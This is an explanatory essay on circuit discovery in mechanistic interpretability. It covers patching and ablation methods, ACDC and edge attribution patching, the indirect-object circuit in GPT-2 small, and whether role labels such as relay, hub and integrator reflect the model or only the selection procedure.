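# Circuit discovery and the roles it reports: does the selected subgraph reflect the model?

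## Circuits, how they are found, and the argument from a circuit to the model

Circuit discovery is a set of methods for finding the small part of a neural network that accounts for one behavior. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research in which researchers try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. A researcher picks a behavior narrow enough to measure, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and represents the network as a graph of connected components. The researcher then removes connections until the remaining subgraph, called the circuit, is small and still produces the behavior.

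Researchers usually describe the subgraph as a process, in which some components detect something in the input, others pass it along and others turn it into an answer. In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified 26 components of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and described them as carrying out a three-step algorithm. Such a description, or pipeline reading, is a claim about the model, but the evidence for it comes from a subgraph that a procedure selected from a much larger graph. The procedure may introduce patterns of its own. A selection artifact is a pattern that the procedure would have produced even if the model lacked it. Judging whether a pipeline is an artifact requires knowing what the procedures measure and how they select components.

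### The transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token position, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a small conventional network), which read from the stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. The match determines how strongly the head attends to that earlier position, from which it copies a transformed "value". The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

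The input to each component is the sum of what all earlier components wrote. It is therefore natural to draw the model as a graph with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from each node to every later one, including nodes many layers away. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. (Twelve layers of twelve heads and one MLP block give exactly this figure if the token embedding counts as a source and each head has separate inputs for query, key and value.) The full graph is about as dense as the order of the layers allows, and it has no hubs, bottlenecks or stages beyond that order. Any finer structure in a circuit appears only when edges are scored and selected.

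The researcher also chooses how detailed the graph is. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) lists several options that researchers use: whole heads, separate queries, keys and values, individual neurons, or a node for each component at each token position. It notes that the choice of connections determines which effects count as direct and which as mediated by another node. This affects which nodes can be called relays, because a node can only relay a signal if the graph has no edge that lets the signal bypass it.

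### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

The simplest way to find out what a component contributes is ablation, which replaces its output with something uninformative. Suppose a component outputs 5 on the input being studied and 4 on average over many inputs, and the model outputs the amount by which the component's value exceeds 3, or 0 if it doesn't. The intact model outputs 2. Mean ablation replaces the 5 with 4, so the model's output falls to 1. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0, so the model's output falls to 0. Half of the drop under zero ablation comes from removing a constant offset that has nothing to do with the input being studied. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, suspected this was the cause, and used mean ablation instead.

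Activation patching replaces the output with the component's own value on a different input. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt that elicits the behavior, then on a corrupted prompt that does not, and then a third time with one value copied across. Noising copies a corrupted value into the clean run, to see what breaks. Denoising copies a clean value into the corrupted run, to see what comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to show that the two directions are not mirror images. Let A and B be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let C combine them and set the output:

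| Circuit | Clean output | Corrupted output | Clean run, A noised | Corrupted run, A denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, noising A destroys the output, so A is necessary, but denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted. In the OR circuit, noising A has no effect because B is enough to produce the output, and denoising A alone restores the output. A study that patches single components in only one direction can therefore miss both A and B.

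Denoising C restores the output in both circuits, but this result is easy to over-interpret because C's activation in a clean run already reflects everything upstream of it. Restoring C shows that the signal passes through C but not where the model computed it. Patching also can't detect components that handle only what the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a sentence about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads. This finds components that handle the person and misses any that represent only that the answer is a country.

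Path patching narrows the intervention from a node to a connection. For an edge from node *i* to node *j*, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the effect as

$$s_{ij}(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[e_{ij} \leftarrow \tilde h]})),$$

where *M* is the measure of behavior, *f* is the model, and the second term comes from a run in which only node *j* receives the substitute value $\tilde h$ from node *i*. Suppose node A writes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, node B copies A, and the output is A + 2B. The clean output is 3. Patching A everywhere takes it to 0. Patching only the direct edge from A to the output takes it to 2, and patching only the edge from A to B takes it to 1. So one unit of A's effect is direct and two units go through B, a division that ordinary patching of A cannot reveal.

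To measure the sender's direct effect on the receiver in a real transformer, Wang and colleagues first store all activations on both prompts. They then run the original prompt, giving the sender its value from the other prompt and freezing every other head at its original value, and record what the receiver would compute. In a last run, they replace only the receiver's value with the recorded one. They don't freeze the MLP blocks, so an effect they call "direct" passes through no other attention head but may pass through an MLP.

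Faithfulness concerns the circuit as a whole. In the test that Hanna and colleagues use, the model runs on the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. The input to a node *v* becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u,$$

where $i_e$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest, $z_u$ is what node *u* writes in the current run and $z'_u$ what it wrote in the corrupted one. If the circuit then scores *m* on the task, the full model scores *b* on clean prompts and *b′* on corrupted ones, normalized faithfulness is (*m* − *b′*)/(*b* − *b′*). On the task of Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small scores 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones in the measurements of Hanna and colleagues. A circuit that scored 3.05 would have a faithfulness of 3.02/3.77, or about 0.80.

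The score depends on choices that have little to do with the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit work, reports several checks instead of one score because the choice of ablation can change the verdict and even reverse the ranking of methods. The score also depends on which edges the tester keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the method selected, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any node that sends at least one selected edge. Source-level evaluation therefore tests a larger subgraph than the one in the diagram, but people who interpret a circuit as a pipeline are usually interpreting the diagram.

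### How discovery methods score and select

Every discovery method scores nodes or edges and then applies a selection rule to turn the scores into a subgraph. Each score is a measurement on the model or an estimate of one. The researcher chooses the rule, which determines how much to keep and in what shape, and could have chosen a different rule for the same scores.

The score and the selection rule are easiest to tell apart in manual path patching. The researcher patches the path from each head to the output, one head at a time, and plots each head's effect on the task. A few heads usually stand out. The researcher examines what these heads attend to and what they write, then repeats the exercise with them as the receivers, working back towards the input. The score is the path-patching effect, and the selection rule is the researcher's judgment of which effects are large enough to pursue.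 For one class of eight heads, Wang and colleagues write that they "arbitrarily" kept the heads whose effect exceeded 2% and that belonged to no other group. They add that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning in an algorithm they named ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the full graph *G* and maintains a shrinking subgraph *H*, visiting nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it tries the incoming edges one by one. It corrupts the edge, runs the model, and measures how far the subgraph's predictions now lie from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The edge goes for good if

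$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau,$$

where τ is a threshold that the user sets. With τ at 0.10 and a current divergence of 0.30, an edge whose removal brings the divergence to 0.34 disappears, and an edge whose removal brings it to 0.45 stays. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges.

ACDC decides whether to prune an edge by comparing *H* with and without it, where *H* has already lost every edge pruned so far. An edge's score therefore depends on earlier pruning decisions, and so on the order in which the algorithm visits the edges. Conmy and colleagues let the user choose the order (their default tries later layers first) and report one case in which it affected the results. Short accounts of ACDC, including the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, instead describe the rule as a threshold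 on each edge's effect in the model.

ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for each edge, which becomes expensive in large networks. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, developed for circuit discovery, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. It rests on a first-order Taylor approximation. For an edge from *u* to *v* the score is

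$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s),$$

the change in what *u* writes, multiplied by the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to the input of *v* on the clean prompt *s*. (The loss is simply the task measure with its sign reversed.) The score answers the question of how much the loss would change if it kept its present slope all the way to the corrupted value. Syed and colleagues then sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top *k*.

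EAP can miss an edge's effect when the loss is flat at the clean input. For example, if the loss is −min(*z*, 1), with *z* = 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting the edge raises the loss from −1 to 0, a real effect of 1. But the gradient at *z* = 3 is zero, so EAP returns 0. Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over *m* steps between the corrupted and the clean input. With five steps in the example, *z* takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is −1 at the first and 0 at the rest, so the average is −0.2, and multiplying by the change of −3 gives 0.6. More steps bring the estimate closer to 1. The full method interpolates between the two prompts' input embeddings, so the activations inside the model need not move in a straight line as they do here. Averaging also allows the KL divergence to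 be used as the loss. Plain EAP can't use it because it takes the gradient at the clean input, where the model's divergence from itself is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is therefore also zero.

These gradient methods only rank edges, and the ranking does not determine how many to keep. The user may choose a number. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) keeps as many edges as ACDC kept on the same inputs, between three and ten. The top-ranked edges do not always form a connected graph, so Hanna and colleagues prefer a greedy search that starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. They then repeatedly delete any node with no incoming or no outgoing edge, so every remaining intermediate node has both, regardless of the scores.

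Another family of methods learns the circuit by training. In the faithfulness formula above, $i_e$ is either 0 or 1. Mask methods let it take values in between, so that each edge carries a blend of clean and corrupted activations. They then use gradient descent to find mask values that preserve the behavior while keeping few edges. The network's weights do not change. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, as a mask method that replaces the on-off choice during training with a probability distribution (the Hard-Concrete). Conmy and colleagues adapted the earlier Subnetwork Probing technique, which masks components instead of edges, adds a sparsity penalty with weight λ, and rounds every entry to 0 or 1 at the end. The trained mask values are the scores and the rounding is the selection, but λ has already determined much of that selection because a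 larger penalty drives more entries to zero during training.

All these methods can also work on a finer graph, whose nodes are learned features. A feature here is a pattern of activation that an auxiliary model has learned to separate out, often one that a person can name. In the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, as Hanna and colleagues describe them, each block's output is split into thousands of features, edges run only to the next layer, and the scores come from a variant of integrated gradients that interpolates activations instead of inputs. Attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, trace how the features active on a given prompt contribute to one another and to the output. These contributions are the scores, and a pruning step cuts the graph to a size that a person can read. The auxiliary model determines the nodes before any scoring begins, so choosing it is an extra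 decision that head-level circuits don't require.

### The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues study indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". S1 and S2 are the two mentions of John (S for subject), and the end position is the last word of the prompt. The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. GPT-2 small gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. For corrupted prompts, the researchers kept the sentence templates but used three unrelated names, so no name repeats and no answer is correct.

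Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They patched the path from each head to the output and found three heads whose corruption sharply lowers the logit difference. These heads attend from the end position to "Mary", with an average attention probability of 0.59, and copy what they attend to. When the researchers fed a name through the matrices that determine a head's output, the name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They named these heads name movers. Two other heads do the opposite and lower the logit of the name they attend to.

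The next step was to find what steers the name movers towards Mary. Patching paths into their queries led to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend from the end position to S2. Corrupting these four paths makes the name movers attend more to John and less to Mary, so the four heads are called S-inhibition heads. Patching paths into the values of the S-inhibition heads then led to two groups of heads active at S2. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the word just after the first "John", relying on previous-token heads that have copied the name there. On this account, both groups signal that the name has occurred before, and where.

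| Class | Heads (layer.head) | Role that Wang and colleagues assign |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy the name at S1 to the following position |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | mark at S2 that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | mark the same by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | carry that signal to the end position and turn attention away from the subject |
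| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over when the name movers are knocked out |

The pipeline reading, in which the model detects the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the other one, follows from the table. The stages occupy successive layers, but this adds no support because edges run only forward. Some of the other evidence is considerably better. To learn what the S-inhibition heads transmit, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with output from altered sentences while the rest of the model ran as usual. When the altered sentence reversed only the positions of the two names, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favored John. When it reversed only the identity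 of the repeated name, the difference fell to 1.77. This means the S-inhibition heads mostly transmit a position in the sentence, and to a lesser extent the name itself. They also gave the model sentences in which both names occur twice, which should confuse a mechanism that works by detecting repetition. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% in control sentences that mentioned the subject an extra time instead.

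The circuit has gaps, most of which Wang and colleagues point out themselves. Its faithfulness is good. With everything else mean-ablated, its logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of full performance. Completeness is a stricter test of whether the circuit and model still agree after the same heads are knocked out of both. They agreed for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets on which they differed by up to 3.09. The researchers discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. The account also covers only attention heads. The model cannot do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer, and the question of what those blocks contribute was left to later work.

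### From the circuit to the model

The IOI study uses a subgraph to draw a conclusion about how GPT-2 small completes a sentence. This kind of argument has five premises, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. **The subgraph carries the behavior.** The evidence is faithfulness, preferably under several kinds of ablation and on inputs that played no part in the discovery. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for several results together: the behavior should come back when the researcher patches the circuit's activations in, disappear when the researcher ablates them, survive when a simpler circuit takes their place, and show the same pattern on examples held back from the discovery.

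2. **The role labels name something measurable.** The evidence is a definition that assigns each node a number, one that could have come out otherwise. The copying test for name movers is of this kind. Words such as "relay", "hub" and "integrator" need definitions just as exact, or two researchers can look at one diagram and disagree with no means of settling it.

3. **The selection rule would not yield those roles unaided.** The evidence is a comparison with a null model, a procedure that generates subgraphs which lack the claimed structure but resemble the circuit in other stated respects. One runs the same selection rule on scores or networks without stages and counts how often stages appear anyway.

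4. **Other adequate methods yield the same roles.** The evidence comes from repeating the discovery with a different score, ablation, set of prompts or selection rule, and comparing the roles that result as well as the lists of nodes. The standard for "adequate", for instance a minimum faithfulness, has to be in place beforehand. Otherwise it is too easy to dismiss whichever method disagrees.

5. **Interventions on the full model bear the roles out.** The evidence is a prediction that follows from the role and could fail, tested with the rest of the network intact. Feeding the S-inhibition heads a false position is an example.

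Therefore, the argument concludes, the model has these stages.

The premises support the conclusion without entailing it, and some support it more strongly than others. Researchers report faithfulness most routinely, but a subgraph can reproduce a behavior perfectly even when its apparent stages result from how it was extracted. Interventions on the full model come closest to testing the conclusion, and a strong enough set of them would make the origin of the diagram almost irrelevant. In practice, researchers usually use the circuit to choose where to intervene. If they test only the chosen nodes and those tests succeed, the claim that only those nodes play the role still depends on the selection rule.

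## What relay, hub and integrator mean

Researchers use the word "hub" for a node where many edges meet, for a node whose removal disturbs many others, and for a head that writes something many later heads read. A node can have one of these properties without the others. Researchers also use "relay" and "integrator" for several distinct properties. A definition of a role can be topological, causal or descriptive. A topological definition depends only on the nodes and edges of the subgraph, a causal one depends on what changes under intervention, and a descriptive one depends on what a head attends to and what it writes.

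### Topological, causal and descriptive definitions

Topological measures count edges and paths. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the circuit has an edge from node *i* to node *j*, and 0 otherwise. The in-degree, out-degree and betweenness of node *i* are

$$k_i^{\text{in}} = \sum_j a_{ji}, \qquad k_i^{\text{out}} = \sum_j a_{ij}, \qquad C_B(i) = \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}},$$

where $\sigma_{jk}$ is the number of shortest paths from *j* to *k* and $\sigma_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through *i*. The sum covers pairs of other nodes that a path connects. These measures ignore the strength of an edge: an edge that barely survived selection counts as much as the strongest one. Betweenness also assumes that signals take the shortest route, which nothing in a transformer requires.

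Causal measures compare outputs under intervention. Suppose node A comes before node B and both can affect the output. Let *Y*(*a*, *b*) be the task measure when the two nodes have their clean values, and let a prime mark a value from the corrupted prompt. Let *b*(*a′*) be the value that B computes when only A has its corrupted value. Then A has the effects

$$\text{total} = Y(a,b) - Y(a', b(a')),$$
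$$\text{direct} = Y(a,b) - Y(a', b),$$
$$\text{mediated} = Y(a,b) - Y(a, b(a')).$$

In the earlier path-patching example, where the output is A + 2B and B copies A, the total, direct and mediated effects are 3, 1 and 2. The direct and mediated effects add up to the total only because the output is a sum. If the output is A AND B, all three effects are 1. If it is A OR B, the total is 1 and the other two are 0.

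Relaying can then be a matter of degree. Dividing the mediated effect by B's own total effect, *Y*(*a*, *b*) − *Y*(*a*, *b′*), gives the share of B's contribution that comes from A. A share near 1 means that B mostly passes on what A wrote. A share near 0 means that B gets its information elsewhere, however important B is. For hubs, the causal counterpart of degree is the number of later nodes whose activation changes by more than some tolerance ε when the researcher ablates the node:

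$$h_i = \#\{\,j : \lVert z_j - z_j^{(i\ \text{ablated})} \rVert > \varepsilon\,\}.$$

An integrator needs a measure of joint dependence. If A and B are now two inputs to one node, and *Y* is that node's output, their interaction is

$$I = Y(a,b) - Y(a',b) - Y(a,b') + Y(a',b').$$

The interaction is zero when the inputs simply add. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates, where a gate is a receiving node together with the nodes that send to it. When the inputs change from 1 to 0, the interaction is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER. A transformer component receives only the sum of earlier outputs, so any joint dependence on those outputs has to come from what the component does with the sum. Having two incoming edges is therefore not evidence that a component integrates its inputs.

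Chen and colleagues propose finding the gates by running discovery twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers all those of OR and ADDER gates, so an edge that appears only in the noising circuit belongs to an AND gate. But each run selects which edges to keep, and if one run is stricter than the other, the comparison mislabels some ADDER gates as AND or OR gates. Selection can also hide a node's joint dependence on its inputs, because a small, faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate. A node with two interchangeable inputs may therefore appear with only one and look like a relay.

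Descriptive definitions are based on observing individual heads, as with the label "name mover" in the IOI circuit. Such a label is easy to check and provides information that degree and effect size cannot, but it does not establish that later components use what the head writes.

| Role | Topological | Causal | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | One edge in, one edge out | Most of its effect comes from one earlier node | Attends to where an earlier head wrote and copies the content |
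| Hub | Degree or betweenness far above comparable nodes | Ablating it changes far more nodes than ablating a comparable one | Writes something that many later heads read |
| Integrator | Two or more edges in, often from different parts of the graph | Non-zero interaction between its inputs | Attends to several items and writes something about their combination |

The columns can conflict, as they do for the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues describe these heads as carrying a signal from one position to another, which makes them relays. As a group, though, they are between seven earlier heads and three name movers, so they look like a hub in a diagram.

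### A hub that depends on one weak edge

Take a model with six nodes, in which S is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and

$$H = S, \quad P = H, \quad Q = H, \quad R = P + Q, \quad Y = H + 0.01R.$$

The graph has seven edges: S→H, H→P, H→Q, H→Y, P→R, Q→R and R→Y. H is the hub by any topological standard that suits a graph this small. It has out-degree 3, and no other node has more than 1. Its betweenness is 4, because every path from S to P, Q, R or Y passes through it, while R has 2 and P and Q have 1 each.

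If we delete R→Y, which contributes 0.02 to an output of 1.02, R no longer has an outgoing edge. The clean-up step that Hanna and colleagues use therefore removes R, then P and Q for the same reason. This leaves S→H→Y, in which H is a relay.

| Measure for H | Seven edges | After deleting R→Y |
|---|---|---|
| In-degree, out-degree | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Betweenness | 4 | 1 |
| Total effect on Y | 1.02 | 1.00 |
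| Direct effect on Y | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Effect mediated by R | 0.02 | 0 |
| Share of H's effect that comes from S | 1 | 1 |

No node's effect on the output changes by more than 0.02, and the smaller circuit has a faithfulness of 98%. By the causal definition, H is a relay in both versions because everything it contributes comes from S. H is also a causal hub in the model because ablating it changes P, Q, R and Y. Pruning doesn't change the model, so H has both causal roles whether or not the diagram includes R→Y.

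Node R has two incoming edges, so it is a topological integrator while it remains in the graph. Its interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which means it only adds its inputs.

### The relay head in a jet tagger

Particle colliders produce jets, narrow sprays of particles, and physicists want to identify the ones that come from top quarks. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this. It has four particle-attention layers with four heads each, and its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random top jet above a random background jet, is 0.979. They ablated the sixteen heads one at a time and kept the six whose removal hurt performance most. With the other ten set to zero, the AUC is still 0.953.

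They then assigned each head a role, using a recovery score, which measures how far denoising that head alone moves the output towards its clean value. To test the circuit, they added the heads in descending order of that score:

| Step | Head | Assigned role | Recovery score | AUC after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0H1 | Primary source | +4.25 | 0.868 |
| 2 | L3H3 | Readout | +0.71 | 0.892 |
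| 3 | L1H0 | Relay | −1.13 | 0.905 |
| 4 | L0H2 | Secondary source | −1.92 | 0.909 |
| 5 | L1H3 | Relay | −2.48 | 0.947 |
| 6 | L1H1 | Relay | −2.95 | 0.953 |

L1H3 is the fifth head added and brings the largest gain of any head after the first. Rai and Ganguly conclude that it works only when the upstream heads are already in place, and they call this conditional sufficiency "the defining signature of a relay node".

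The sequence does not show that the gain is conditional. Showing that would require a second measurement in which L1H3 joins a smaller set, such as L0H1 alone, and adds less. In the published sequence, L1H3 joins only once, at a step determined by its recovery score. Ablating it also reduced the logit difference by 1.47, the second-largest loss among the sixteen heads after L0H1's 1.49, so it might have brought a large gain at any step. Even a conditional gain would fit an integrator as well as a relay, because the second input of an AND gate is useless without the first but does not pass on anything from it.

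The pairwise ablations in the same study are more informative. The reported figures imply that removing L0H1 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.51 and removing L1H3 alone lowers it by 1.50. Removing both lowers it by 2.57. So with L0H1 gone, removing L1H3 still lowers the logit difference by 1.06, about 70% of its effect in the intact model. If L1H3 mainly passed on what L0H1 wrote, this remaining effect would be much smaller. L1H3's effect shows almost no dependence on the secondary source, L0H2 (removing both lowers the logit difference by 2.25, against 2.23 for the sum of their separate effects). L1H3 could still be relaying from the two sources in a way that shows only when both are missing, which pairwise ablation would not detect.

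The logic gates suggest that redundancy makes the joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses. When either of two inputs is enough, removing one has no effect, but removing both causes the full loss. An AND gate or a chain makes the joint loss smaller than the sum. Rai and Ganguly instead interpret a smaller joint loss as redundancy, with one head compensating for the other. On the logic-gate reading, the shortfall of 0.44 for L0H1 and L1H3 is modest evidence that one head partly depends on the other.

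The strongest cases of supposed redundancy are pairs of heads in the same layer, and their numbers look odd. Removing L1H0 and L1H3 together causes a loss of 0.738, the same as removing L1H0 alone, although removing L1H3 alone causes twice that loss. In all four same-layer pairs, the joint loss equals the loss from removing one of the two heads alone, to within rounding. This would happen if the second ablation in a layer accidentally undid the first. There may be another explanation, but it would be unwise to infer roles from these four values without checking the code.

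The recovery score also has problems as a measure of role. The study calls it a direct effect, but it is a total effect, because all later components respond to the inserted value. Its denominator is the gap between the clean and corrupted averages, which is only −0.068 on a scale where top and background jets differ by about 6. However, the signs of the scores stayed the same when the researchers corrupted the input in a different way. They also measured how much L1H3's output changes when L0H1's clean output is inserted into the corrupted run, and found a substantial change (the difference vector has length 1.40). Relaying requires such a change, but the measurement stops at L1H3, so it doesn't show whether the part that changes is the part that matters for classification.

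The descriptive evidence also fits the "relay" label poorly. L0H1 attends to pairs of particles with low combined mass (a correlation of −0.43 with the logarithm of that mass), while the heads called relays favor pairs with high combined mass. The architecture supplies these pairwise features directly to the attention heads, so L1H3 can obtain them without L0H1. L1H3 is clearly important and depends somewhat on L0H1, but calling it a relay overstates what the experiments found.

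### Seven roles in the nervous system of a worm

Neuroscientists have assigned roles from wiring diagrams for longer, and the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a convenient case because its diagram is complete. Pan, Sinha and Chatterjee (2010), in *Mesoscopic organization reveals the constraints governing Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system*, divided 279 connected neurons into six modules, groups with dense connections inside and sparser ones between. They then used two measures that *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks* applies to the chemistry of cells:

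$$z_i = \frac{\kappa_i - \bar{\kappa}}{\sigma_\kappa}, \qquad P_i = 1 - \sum_{c=1}^{m} \left(\frac{\kappa_{ic}}{k_i}\right)^2.$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is the number of links that neuron *i* has inside its own module, and $\bar{\kappa}$ and $\sigma_\kappa$ are its mean and standard deviation across the module's neurons. $\kappa_{ic}$ is the number of links from neuron *i* to module *c*, $k_i$ is the neuron's total number of links, and *m* is the number of modules. The participation coefficient *P* is 0 if all of a neuron's links stay within one module and approaches 1 as they spread evenly over many modules.

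| Role | Within-module degree *z* | Participation *P* |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-peripheral | below 0.7 | up to 0.05 |
| Peripheral | below 0.7 | 0.05 to 0.62 |
| Satellite connector | below 0.7 | 0.62 to 0.8 |
| Kinless | below 0.7 | above 0.8 |
| Provincial hub | above 0.7 | up to 0.3 |
| Connector hub | above 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.75 |
| Global hub | above 0.7 | above 0.75 |

The cut-offs make some of these roles as fragile as the hub in the six-node graph. A well-connected neuron with nine links in its own module and one in another has *P* = 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, so it is a provincial hub. If one of the nine links moves to the other module and *z* stays above 0.7, *P* rises to 0.32 and the neuron becomes a connector hub.

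Pan and colleagues found 28 provincial hubs and 23 connector hubs. They suggest that provincial hubs coordinate activity locally and connector hubs integrate it across the whole system. Twenty of the 23 connector hubs belong to circuits already known from experiments in which removing neurons disrupted a behavior. They include all the command interneurons, which control forward and backward movement.

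To find out how much of this follows from degree alone, Pan and colleagues built a thousand randomized networks by repeatedly swapping the endpoints of pairs of connections, so that every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. The randomized networks have very few provincial hubs and ultra-peripheral neurons, so those roles reflect how the worm's connections are arranged. Most command interneurons, however, still score high on within-module degree after randomization, and Pan and colleagues attribute their role as connecting hubs to their high overall degree. These neurons are known to be important for movement, but the role label adds little to the observation that they have many connections. Degree alone seems to explain less of the overlap between hubs and known circuits. In one randomized example, only 23 of 49 connector or global hubs belonged to such circuits, compared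 with 20 of 23 in the real network.

Neither *z* nor *P* measures joint dependence, so it remains open whether connector hubs integrate anything in the causal sense. *Flow-based network analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2015) assigns roles by simulating a signal that diffuses along the directed connections. The simulation accounts for more than a neuron's immediate links, but it still computes the flow from anatomy, and the study describes diffusion as a simplification of real propagation. *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022) measured propagation directly by activating neurons and recording responses across 23,427 pairs. The measured propagation predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than anatomy did. This is partly because neurons also signal through released molecules that travel outside the synapses, so even a complete wiring diagram can leave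 out some causal connections.

### The same heads under different tasks

A causal role could also be real but hold only for some tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested whether the same heads keep their roles when only the question changes. Each prompt states which of the connections A→B, B→C and A→C are present. One question asks whether both A→B and B→C are present, and another asks whether A→C is. The facts stay the same, so any difference in a head's effects comes from the task.

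In each of five open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they followed three attention heads (H1, H2 and H3, in order of depth) and one later point in the residual stream. Two measures capture what a head does:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}, \qquad P_i = m - m_i^{\text{replace}}.$$

Influence $I_{ij}$ is the response at site *j* when the researchers push site *i* up and down by δ = 2 standard deviations along a fixed direction. Importance $P_i$ (unrelated to the participation coefficient) is the drop in *m*, the correct answer's lead in logits, when they replace the activation at site *i* with an average one. All other components can change in response, so both are total effects.

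Influence changed with the question. In the smallest model, H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.0107 to 0.0238, and its influence on H2 went from −0.0145 to 0.0010. To compare whole patterns, Mohapatra and Bassett treated the influence values for each task as a vector and measured the angle between the two vectors, then did the same for importance. With all four sites included, influence rotated more than importance in all four models they compared, by 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B but by less than 1 degree in Falcon-H1-7B. However, the residual-stream site accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance vectors, so it largely fixes their direction. For the heads alone, the picture is mixed:

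| Model | Rotation of influence among heads | Rotation of head importance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48° | 1.17° |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.91° | 9.42° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.48° | 4.89° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 8.50° | 12.65° |

The confidence intervals for the differences between these two columns all include zero. In Gemma the pattern of influence among the three heads barely turned at all. (The angle ignores a uniform change in size, so the effects themselves could still have grown or shrunk.)

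A second experiment gives a clearer result. The model had to report either Fact 1 (A→B) or Fact 2 (B→C), and the researchers added a vector to its early activations to switch which fact it reported, without changing the written question. In Gemma and Qwen, the switch worked on all 512 prompts where the two answers differ. Without the vector, changing Fact 1 altered H3's output in Gemma by a mean squared distance of 16.4, and changing Fact 2 altered it by 0.2. With the vector, the figures were 0.1 and 16.7. H3 therefore lost its role if that role is defined as carrying Fact 1, but kept it almost perfectly if the role is defined as carrying whichever fact the task calls for.

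H3 has little effect on the answer, though. Restoring its original output with the edit still in place undid 1.6% of the edit's effect in Gemma and 1.4% in Qwen, and the figures for H2 were lower. The selection step also favored trios in which more than one head affects the answer, so the study shows that some heads change what they respond to, but not how common this is.

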